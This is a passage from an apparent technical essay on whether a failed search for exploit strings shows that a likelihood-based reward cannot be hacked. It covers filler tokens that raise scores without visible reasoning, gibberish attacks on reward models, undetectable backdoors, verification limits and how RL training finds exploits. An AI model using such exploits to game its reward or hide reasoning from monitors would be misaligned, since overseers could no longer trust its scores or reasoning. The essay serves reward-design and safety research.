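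A designer could try something similar with likelihood lift. Suppose that, among 1,000 content-free phrases written by a language model, one in ten gains at least 0.01 per token, one in a hundred gains at least 0.02, and the best gains 0.03. If that pattern continued, the best of a million phrases would gain about 0.06. A search that stopped at 1,000 phrases and found no gain above 0.05 would then be much less reassuring than it sounds. If the gains levelled off at 0.02 instead, the same failure would be more convincing.

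Such a forecast would require scoring each phrase on enough questions that noise doesn't produce the highest gains. The straight line also can't continue forever under plain log-probability, because the scorer's error limits the average gain. Nobody appears to have tested how accurate such forecasts are on a likelihood reward.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses intermediate scores differently, to estimate how often a rare behavior occurs. Its method draws prompts from a stated distribution, sets a cutoff that only the most extreme results pass, generates variations of those prompts that also pass it, and repeats with a higher cutoff. The product of the fractions that pass each stage estimates the overall rate. For a likelihood reward, if a tenth of the strings pass each of five stages and a fifth of the final set are exploits,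 the estimated exploit rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or two in a million.

The method was applied to excessively long outputs from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, so a rate means little unless the designer states the distribution.

Methods that move towards rare events through small changes can miss an isolated exploit, just as an optimiser can. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes local changes to sampled text, and it found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, samples from the copy, and weights the results to recover the original rate. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it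 was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids this training by shifting compute towards promising partial texts as the model writes them.

A retrained copy may learn to produce only the easiest examples. Its samples can then look consistent while missing most of the ways the event could happen, which makes the estimate too low. The method also needs a training signal that leads towards the event. A likelihood reward provides one for finding high-scoring strings, but the designer would still have to separate exploits from good forecasts.

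Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can miss an exploit, or find one too rare to come up in practice, whereas a forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Their forecast did not cover adversaries who adapt to the model's responses. A policy adapts during training, so a rate measured beforehand can be out of date after the first few updates.

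## Has a failed search of this kind been overturned?

No one has published a search against a likelihood reward, so there is no failed one to overturn. The closest precedent is research on filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots placed between a question and its answer. Filler that is the same for every question is a content-free universal string. In 2023 researchers found that filler mostly did not help language models reach correct answers. By 2026 several groups had found large gains, though on newer models and different tasks.

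### The failures of 2023

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so written reasoning might help partly by adding tokens, regardless of their content. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with ellipses on eight multiple-choice tasks. The ellipses ranged widely in length, up to that of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for each question. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

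The test was weaker than it looks from the number of lengths tried. On seven of the eight tasks, genuine reasoning raised accuracy by less than five percentage points or lowered it, so filler had little room to help. On the eighth, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but filler still didn't help.

Other tests in 2023 found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. The GPT-3 tests measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which makes them the closest of the early tests to a likelihood reward. But GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on grade-school word problems, so even the early evidence was not entirely negative.

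*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler. A 34-million-parameter model was trained to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits added modulo 10. On lists of 12 items, the model was 100% accurate with filler, while models trained without it reached 66%, close to chance. When the training data contained only filler, accuracy was no better than without it. The data also had to include worked solutions whose steps did not depend on one another, since filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but does not let it write down a result and use it in the next step.

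Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but warned against assuming larger models would fail too.

### Gains in newer models

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that filler text consisting of the numbers up to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45% to 51% on mathematics problems answered without written reasoning. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, found that accuracy on questions linking two facts rose smoothly with the amount of filler.

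Two studies from July 2026 tested the effect more widely. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave open-weight models five worked examples that also contained filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models using ten worked examples and the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The first five rows of the table come from Brauer and colleagues and the rest from Baherwani and colleagues.

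| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Add two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Kimi K2.5, writing its own filler | System of equations | 28.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
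| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-step arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The Kimi K2.5 result includes only the 71% of attempts in which the model wrote filler as instructed, and those attempts may have skewed towards easier problems. But when the researchers supplied the filler, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 31% to 46%.

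Both studies found that the filler has to come after the question. For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. The same text before the question changed the scores by +1.6 and −1.6, about the size of the sampling error.

One of the largest reported gains is probably misleading. Opus 4.6 appeared to improve by 30 points on arithmetic, but when asked to produce counting filler, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of responses, against instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which can leave mostly easier problems. They were able to stop Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning, which lowered its score with filler from 67% to about 57%, the figure in the table.

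### Filler can raise likelihood without raising accuracy

Most of this work reports accuracy, but some of the results also apply to likelihood rewards. Baherwani and colleagues sampled answers nearly in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Each multiplication problem has one correct answer, so average accuracy is close to the average raw probability of that answer. The result for Opus 4.5 therefore suggests that counting from 1 to 100 would raise a raw-probability reward by about 0.10 per question.

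They also measured changes in log-probability directly for Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication.

| Prompt and filler | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples, counting | 57.3% | 60.9% | +0.630 |
| Ten worked examples, digits of pi | 70.3% | 69.8% | +0.329 |
| Ten worked examples, counting | 70.3% | 67.9% | +0.085 |

In the last two rows, log-probability rose while accuracy stayed level or fell. This can happen because a small increase in the probability of a very unlikely answer raises its log-probability a lot. Raising an answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 nats but less than one percentage point of expected accuracy. A search that measured only accuracy could therefore miss a string that raises a log-probability reward, though clipping would remove some of this gain.

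These products have seven or eight digits, so if the table gives natural logarithms for the whole answer, the gain of 0.63 is 0.08 or 0.09 per digit. That is close to the 0.096 per token that nearby source text gained in Ranard's audit, although Ranard used the clipped score. On arithmetic at least, a fixed string with no information about the answer can raise the likelihood a frozen model assigns to that answer. The string was one of 17 simple types, such as counting, prime numbers and animal names, and needed no optimisation.

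The older paper *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) tested a recurrent network trained with filler after every word. On one sentence, perplexity fell from 24.1 to 21.7, a drop of about 0.10 nats per token. The paper presents this sentence as an example of a benefit, so it doesn't show the average effect. The network had learned to use filler during training, whereas a frozen scorer cannot adapt to it.

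### Why the early failures did not carry over

The filler's position doesn't explain the difference, because Lanham and colleagues put their ellipses between the question and the answer, where filler later worked. Brauer and colleagues found that dots helped about as much as counting or the alphabet, so the type of filler doesn't fully explain it either.

How much filler helps clearly depends on the task. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on systems of equations but only 3 on adding two recalled facts. In the earlier *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) padded questions with periods for seven models, including DeepSeek V3, and found no improvement. They used different tasks and told the models to ignore the periods, whereas Brauer and colleagues gave examples in which filler came before a correct answer.

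Worked examples in the prompt can determine whether a search succeeds. Baherwani and colleagues found that, at one filler length, only 4 of the 17 types of filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but all 17 did when it had two. The types that hurt most without examples tended to help most with five or ten.

The gains from counting also vary by model. None of the seven open-weight models that Baherwani and colleagues tested gained more than 1.5 points on arithmetic from counting, but four gained at least 3 points on multiplication. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and no special training. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 percentage points. This was the best result among many combinations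 of filler type and length, so it probably overstates the gain a designer would see on new questions.

None of these later studies reran the 175-billion-parameter model from 2023 on the tasks where filler now works, so we can't separate the effect of newer models from that of better-chosen tasks. The 2023 result may still be correct for that model, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that filler doesn't help language models in general. Replacing the scorer, questions or prompt used with a likelihood reward therefore calls for a new search, even if the reward formula stays the same.

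### Extra computation or a change of prompt style?

One explanation is that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. A transformer reads from left to right, so it can do this only at positions after the question. Brauer and colleagues tested the idea by pairing questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from the first question into its run on the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both prompts, so the change must have come from what the model had computed at those positions.

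The other explanation is that filler changes how the model treats the prompt, without the model doing any work on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions from attending to anything before them. For Qwen3-235B with no worked examples, the gain in log-probability was 0.641, compared with 0.630 when the filler positions could attend to the question. Nearly all the accuracy gain remained too.

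Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, found that putting a long row of slashes before the question raised six models' accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 0.3 to 2.6 points. They attributed this to a shift in the activations of the model's first layer, and obtained similar gains by changing the activations directly.

Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. With ten worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of multiplications correctly. Adding a list of animal names reduced this to zero, because the model wrote long responses instead of using the short answer format. A much smaller shift toward or away from the short format could easily be mistaken for a change in ability.

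Each explanation seems to be right in some cases. The copying experiment is strong evidence of computation in DeepSeek V3, and the blocking experiment is equally strong evidence that Qwen3-235B's gain without worked examples had another cause. Extra positions don't always help, though. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang (2026) found that wordier reasoning improved accuracy even when placeholders replaced its numbers, but filler of the same length produced none of that improvement.

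Neither explanation conflicts with the information limit, because the answer to a multiplication follows from the question, so all of the scorer's surprisal at the answer is error. If the reward is meant to encourage written reasoning, filler is an exploit under either explanation. Putting the filler into every prompt, which is the remedy for other universal strings, should work here too. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, the benefit levelled off and eventually declined as filler grew longer, so a policy that added more would probably gain little.

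### Repeating the question works more reliably

A repeated question gives the scorer no new information. A search for one universal string would miss it, because its text changes with each question.

Leviathan and colleagues found that, for models answering without written reasoning, sending the whole prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task, and significantly reduced it in none. Each word can draw only on the words before it, so the complete question is available to every word only in the second copy. The benefit was largest on tasks where early words most needed information that came later. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%, because the second copy of the list came after the request for that name.

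When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made results significantly better in only 5 of 28 tests and significantly worse in 1. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B on five text benchmarks. Repetition added an average of 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 0.67 with the default prompt.

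Ranard's scaffold already shows the scorer the start of the equation twice, even when the forecast is blank, so the baseline probably includes some of this benefit. If a reward showed the question only once, a policy could get the whole benefit by restating the question.

### A missing start token can look like an exploit

Some models predict text far worse without the special start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* attributes this to attention heads mixing in too much information from other tokens when the start token isn't there to absorb their spare attention.

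Whether the scoring prompt should include a start token depends on the scorer. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models follow no consistent convention for the start token, and that training with or without it makes little difference to later performance. Problems arise when the scoring prompt omits a token that the model learned to rely on.

If the scoring code adds the token to prompts with an auxiliary string but not to the baseline, every string, even a single dot, would appear to be a powerful exploit. If it adds the token only to the baseline, every string would appear harmful, and a search could fail even though real exploits exist. A simple check is to pass an empty string through the code that normally handles the policy's text. Its lift over a baseline with the same layout should be exactly zero.

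How a model is run can also affect its score. On the same multiplication problems, Baherwani and colleagues measured a baseline of 90.6% for Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines and 99.3% through a commercial service. That gap is nearly as large as Opus 4.5's gain from filler, so comparing a baseline from one setup with test scores from the other could create or hide an effect of that size.

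## What separates a bounded search from a proof?

When a search finds no exploit, the designer can say something like "none of the 300,000 strings we tried, each at most 20 tokens long, raised the mean score by more than 0.03 on these 731 answers with this scorer, scaffold and scoring formula." A proof would cover every string a policy could write. The information limit is such a proof for average gains, but it only caps them at the scorer's error, which may be large.

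### What each bound leaves out

A search that limits response length can miss an exploit completely. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would like a response. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but a fixed token substitution turned its responses into gibberish before they were scored. Against one leading reward model, the gibberish averaged 33.64, compared with 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. They then scored the gibberish cut off at intervals of 256 tokens. The average stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about 7, but was above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

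Someone who tested only the shortened strings would have missed the jump in score. But the attacking model had trained on full-length responses, so we don't know what a search limited to 1,792 tokens would have found. The jump may also depend on the content of the last 256 tokens rather than on length. Still, a score that stays low up to the length limit may rise beyond it.

The result of a search depends just as much on which strings it tries. The same team scored 800 random strings of 2,048 tokens, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A second version of the trained attack, which used a different substitution, beat the GPT-5 answer in all 800 attempts.

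The threshold can't usefully be smaller than the noise. If a candidate string's effect varied from one equation to the next as much as that of nearby source text in Ranard's audit, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, a search would have roughly these limits:

| Answers scored | Standard error | Cutoff of two standard errors | True lift that passes the cutoff 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
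| 10 | 0.051 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| 731 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 1,363 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The values in the last column are higher than the cutoff because a string whose true lift equals the cutoff passes only half the time. A low cutoff also lets many strings pass by luck. If the designer tried 152,000 strings with no effect, about 3,500 would pass a cutoff of two standard errors, so the strings that pass need to be retested on fresh answers.

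Some reward functions give credit for gains far too small for such a test to detect. Gurung and Lapata's reward function starts giving credit when perplexity falls by 0.05%, which is a rise of 0.0005 in average log-probability. With the noise in the table, distinguishing that rise from zero would take about 420,000 answers, although averages over whole chapters should be much less noisy.

The same model can give a string different scores depending on how it is run. Ranard obtained the log-probabilities from a commercial service that runs the two scorers, but a search guided by gradients would need its own copy of the weights. The designer should therefore rescore the best strings on the system that will supply the reward.

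The scaffold also limits the claim, because a string that fails in one layout might still work in another. Ranard tried small variants of the scaffold in early work and saw similar results, but only for forecasts.

### Checking every short string

A designer can test every very short string, so that the search misses none of them. Suppose the scorer has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the designer tests each string on 100 answers, and the equipment scores 1,000 string-answer pairs per second. A moderately faster or slower speed would not change the conclusion.

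| String length | Number of strings | Time | Time with 1,000 times the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 152,000 | 4 hours | 15 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 73 years | 27 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 11 million years | 11,000 years |

Anyone who can run the scorer can check every individual token. A large laboratory could check every pair of tokens with a lot of compute, but checking every triple is infeasible.

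Dropping weak strings early saves little work if the result has to remain certain. The true ending gains 0.569 on average, so a string that has gained nothing so far could in principle gain about that much on each remaining answer. To be sure that the string's average over 100 answers can't exceed 0.05, the designer has to score it on about 92 of them. Dropping strings after ten answers would save most of the work, but the search could then miss an exploit.

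Checking every single-token string proves that none of the 152,000 tokens gains more than the threshold on the tested answers, and this result doesn't depend on a detection rate. Extending it to new answers from the same source requires a statistical margin, because a token with a large true gain may have done badly on the tested answers by chance. A margin of five standard errors covers all 152,000 tokens at once with about 95% confidence. If the best token gained 0.03 on 1,363 equations, the designer could conclude that no token's true average gain exceeds about 0.05. For pairs, the margin grows only to about seven standard errors, so the main obstacle to checking longer strings is computing time.

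The check proves nothing about strings of two tokens, since tokens that do nothing alone may have an effect in combination. For example, a single token can't express the instruction "repeat the line above".

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) starts with the same brute-force method, evaluating a small transformer on every possible input, but calls it untenable for larger models. The paper then uses knowledge of how the small model works to derive shorter proofs. Nobody understands an 8-billion-parameter scorer as completely.

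### What prompts can reach

A successful search proves that a working string exists, because anyone can run the string it found. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used such searches to study how far short prompts can control a model's next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for strings of at most ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They built strings of up to three tokens greedily, one token at a time, and used GCG for longer ones.

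On 5,000 passages, the search made the actual next token the top choice more than 97% of the time for all three models tested. When the targets were the 75 tokens a model already considered most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. With targets drawn evenly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time. Some tokens initially among the least likely became the top choice after four or fewer added tokens.

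Each success proves that some prompt can produce the output, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works, so the 46% is a lower bound on the share of these outputs that prompts can produce. Like the strings in *Claudini*, the prompts it found are each tailored to one target and are not content-free exploits.

The same paper proves a result in the other direction, a limit on what any prompt can do to one self-attention layer. Suppose a position's weighted average over the original text alone is x, and its attention weights sum to g before the layer scales them to add up to 1. With k more tokens, the output becomes

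(g·x + Σ wⱼvⱼ) / (g + Σ wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the unscaled weight on added token j, and vⱼ is the vector that token contributes. If the added tokens' input vectors have a limited length, then no wⱼ can exceed some value w_max, and no vⱼ can be longer than some v_max.

To make the layer output a target y, the k added tokens have to cancel any part of x that is at right angles to y. Together they can cancel a length of at most k·w_max·v_max / g. If that part of x is longer than this, no string of k tokens can make the layer output y.

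The limit can be too loose to rule anything out, because w_max grows exponentially with the size of the layer's weights and input vectors. With ten tokens, g = 100 and v_max = 1, an exponent of 2 makes w_max about 7.4, so the tokens can cancel a length of at most 0.74. An exponent of 10 raises that limit to about 2,200, far more than is needed to cancel any output of ordinary length.

A language model stacks many such layers, and the theorem doesn't carry over to the stack. The theorem treats x and g as fixed, which is true only in the first layer. If the string comes before the text, the first layer mixes it into the vectors for all the later text, so x and g in the second layer depend on the string. The model also applies nonlinear functions between attention layers and adds each layer's input back to its output. Bhargava and colleagues list the extension to such blocks as an open question.

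A proof about a reward would also need to rule out much more than the theorem does. The theorem excludes one exact output at a time, but a string can raise the reward by producing any of a vast number of internal states that make the answer more likely.

### Replacing tokens with arbitrary vectors

Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. A string of 20 tokens therefore becomes a sequence of 20 vectors, each from a fixed set of about 152,000. If the designer instead allows any vector in each position, the allowed inputs still include every 20-token string, so the best sequence of vectors must score at least as well as the best string.

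*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes training the vectors directly as an upper bound on what a search over real tokens could achieve. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes the weaker claim that such training could "perhaps upper-bound" an attacker's chance of success.

The caution is justified because the upper bound is the score of the best possible vectors, and gradient descent may not find them. It improves the vectors in small steps and can stop where no small step helps, even when much better vectors exist. Suppose the best string gains 0.10, the best vectors gain 0.30, and training ends with vectors that gain 0.06. A designer who took 0.06 as the upper bound would wrongly conclude that no string could gain 0.10.

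Some evidence suggests that training does fall short in this way. *Prefix-Tuning* found that, with little data, starting from the model's activations on real words worked much better than starting from random values. If training always reached the best solution, the starting point would not matter. Part of the difference may instead come from how well each solution carries over to new examples.

The designer can test for this problem on a single answer. If the true ending fits in the slot, it is one of the allowed inputs, so vectors trained from a random start should score at least as well. If they don't, training has not reached the upper bound. The designer should also start some runs from the best strings that other searches have found.

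Even a valid upper bound could be too high to be useful. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reports that one trained vector lay relatively far from the embedding of any real token, so a large gain from free vectors may not be achievable with text. Allowing only weighted averages of real embeddings would lower the bound while still covering every string, but the designer would still need a method guaranteed to find the maximum, or at least a number that the maximum can't exceed.

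### Formal verification

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes testing, which checks a single input, from formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a region. Most verifiers do this by tracking the range of values each part of the network could take, erring toward ranges that are too wide rather than too narrow.

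In their small example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each y then lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that uses only these two ranges computes that y₁ + y₂ lies between −4 and 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The simple method ignores that both values depend on the same inputs, and the error can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for part of a calculation, the final bounds moved by less than 6 in four-layer networks and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

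For a likelihood reward, a verifier would return a number that no string's lift can exceed, and a search would return the largest lift it found. If the search found 0.02 and the verifier returned 0.03, the designer would know the largest possible lift to within 0.01. If the verifier instead returned 1.5, the designer couldn't tell whether the scorer was vulnerable or the verifier was imprecise.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show that the gap between a failed attack and a proof can be wide even for small attention models. In a synthetic test, they tried to prove that no small change to the input could turn a positive output negative. Their method gives the tightest bound possible from the ranges of the attention scores alone. It certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none of the 600 cases with 32. In those 32-token cases, the attack mostly failed,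 and the best attack still left the output at about +0.07 on average. But the verifier could only guarantee that the output stayed above −0.47, so it could not rule out a negative output.

Verifying whole language models is much further off. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call the field "at a very early stage". They tested sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including the compact model TinyBERT. In each task, they changed one word's embedding and measured how far they could move it before the verifier stopped guaranteeing the same classification. On the six-layer models, their more precise method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. But it took an average of 974 seconds per task on one dataset, compared with 11 for the earlier method.

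These tasks differ from a search for exploits in scale and in the region they cover. The verifier considers all vectors within a small distance of one word's embedding, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words. An exploit could use any token in the vocabulary, and a region large enough to include them all would probably make the bounds useless. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) fits its regions to sets of paraphrases instead. On BERT-tiny, this showed differences between attention heads that a ball around the input could not reveal. But a set of paraphrases is far smaller than the set of all possible strings.

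A proof about universal strings also has to cover many questions together, with the same string in all of them, which makes the calculation much larger. Verifying each question separately gives the best lift any string could achieve on that question, and if the slot is long enough, that string could state the answer. Suppose "the answer is A" gains 0.5 on one question and loses 0.5 on another whose answer is B, while "the answer is B" does the reverse. Averaging the best result for each question gives 0.5, although each string averages zero over the two questions.

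A result in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) suggests that a list of tokens can be easier to handle than a continuous region. The paper studies a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. The head's output in a chosen direction is Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the attention score of position j and hⱼ is the value read there. This output exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. If the position doing the reading is fixed, each term in the sum depends on only one token. The verifier can therefore choose the token that maximizes each term separately, then repeat this with different values of λ to find the maximum output.

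For 20 positions and 152,000 tokens, that means about 3 million terms for each value of λ, instead of some 10¹⁰³ strings. The method should apply to a head in the first layer of Ranard's scorer, because the answer tokens come after the slot and don't change with the string. From the second layer on, the vector at each position in the slot depends on the tokens before it, so the verifier can no longer choose the vectors separately. The best string for one head may also be a poor choice for the others. Ataei tested certificates on each head of GPT-2 small individually, using continuous changes to the inputs, but not on the whole model.

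### How hard is the general problem?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that a computer is unlikely to be able to decide quickly, for every transformer encoder, whether some input reaches a given score. A transformer encoder is a model that reads a text and returns a score, so this is close to asking whether an exploit exists. The slow progress of verifiers may therefore not be only a matter of engineering.

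The problem is undecidable for some idealised transformers if the input can be any length, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. If the length is limited, an algorithm can try every input, but the problem is NP-complete, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. If the length is unlimited but numbers have fixed precision, as on real computers, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, which is harder still.

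NP-completeness also means that an auditor can check a proposed exploit by running the scorer, but has no known general way to write a short, easily checked proof that none exists.

The problem can be hard even for a single attention head. Ataei proves that computing the exact maximum is NP-hard with just two tokens if the reading position also varies and each input coordinate can take any value within a range. Once the attention scores can move by a moderate amount, no efficient method can even guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP.

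These are worst-case results, and the proofs use transformers built to be difficult. A particular trained scorer might have enough structure for a proof. But a designer can't expect a general-purpose verifier that quickly gives a definite answer for every scorer.

### Flaws that no feasible search can find

Cryptography gives a stronger reason not to treat a failed search as a proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw in a classifier, then use a secret key to slightly alter any input and get a chosen output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key who can only query the model has almost no chance, with any feasible amount of computation, of finding even one input on which it differs from the honest version.

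For some simple types of model, the flaw stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) examines the same question for neural networks and language models, assuming that training includes a step that obscures how the model works.

A practical search would almost never detect such a flaw in a scorer, however well it had detected other planted exploits. No efficient search can therefore be guaranteed to work on every possible scorer. This doesn't make a hidden flaw likely in an ordinary open-weight model, since the known constructions require someone to plant the flaw deliberately.

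The way an attacker plants the flaw also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If ordinary training can teach a model the secret rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker avoids this by tampering with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. But Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't show that a search could find the first one.

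## Does a failed search predict what training will find?

Training is a bounded search, so it has almost no chance of finding a cryptographic flaw that no feasible search can find. A designer who only wants to know whether a training run will go wrong therefore does not need a proof that the reward cannot be hacked. If a search is at least as good as training at finding every exploit that training could reach, its failure is good evidence that training will not find an exploit either.

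That condition is hard to meet, because adversarial search and training are good at finding different strings. Suppose a scorer has a 30% chance of containing a gibberish exploit and, independently, a 30% chance of containing one written in ordinary prose. Training would find the gibberish exploit 1% of the time if it exists, and the prose exploit 60% of the time if it exists. These numbers and the detection rates in the table are invented for illustration.

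| Search that failed | Detection rate, gibberish | Detection rate, prose | Chance that training finds an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18% |
| Token search guided by gradients | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Phrases written by a language model | 0% | 80% | 5% |

The token search finds more exploits overall, but when it fails, that is very weak evidence that training will find none, because the search mostly rules out text the policy would never have written.

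### How far training can travel

If the untrained policy writes 10,000 strings and none is a hack, its hack rate could still be as high as about 300 per million, by the rule of three. Training draws many more samples. In one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' setups, a single pass through 7,000 problems with 32 attempts at each would produce 224,000 attempts. At that rate, about 67 of them would be hacks.

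More samples matter less if exploits are only the upper end of ordinary variation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) analyses best-of-n selection when a checker's scores and the true quality follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The expected quality of the winner is ρ times the expected highest score, which grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of samples. Going from 10,000 samples to a million therefore raises both by only about a quarter. But in this model more selection never lowers quality, so it can't describe a stock phrase that the policy rarely writes and the scorer badly overrates. Such a phrase has no effect until a sample includes it.

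Best-of-n selection also stays close to the original policy. If no scores tie, the winner's position in the original ranking, as a fraction u from worst to best, has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. A policy that has learned to write one string every time has a KL divergence of log(1/p), where p is the string's original probability. It would also reach 8.2 nats if the original policy wrote that string about once in 3,700 attempts.

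Training can go further because each update changes what the policy samples next. A policy that initially produces a string with a probability of one in a billion (20.7 nats) could learn to produce it often by first writing shorter plans, then blander ones, then a single stock phrase, if each step raises the reward. If the intermediate strings don't raise the reward, training is no more likely than sampling to find the exploit.

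Trainers often limit this movement by subtracting from the reward β times the KL divergence from the original policy. With a raw reward r, the optimal policy multiplies each string's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. A string with an original probability of one in a million therefore needs to gain about 13.8β more than the policy's usual writing before it makes up half the output. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a β of 0.001 on short answers, where a gain of 0.014 would be enough. *NOVER* used a β of 0.1, so the string would need to gain 1.38, more than twice what the true ending gained in Ranard's audit. However, *NOVER* ranks the attempts instead of using raw gains, which removes most of this protection.

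The policy also has knowledge that a token search lacks. It takes the question as input, so it can restate the question or list plausible answers, and it has a concept of what an instruction is. The one agent in *Claudini* that came up with copying the target used this kind of knowledge.

### When a lift of 0.01 counts as much as a lift of 1

Many of these training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. In their survey, Yang and colleagues define each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update reinforces that attempt. The table shows a group of eight in which seven attempts have no lift and one has some.

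| Lift of the one attempt | Group average | Standard deviation | Its advantage | Its advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.0033 | 2.65 | 0.00875 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

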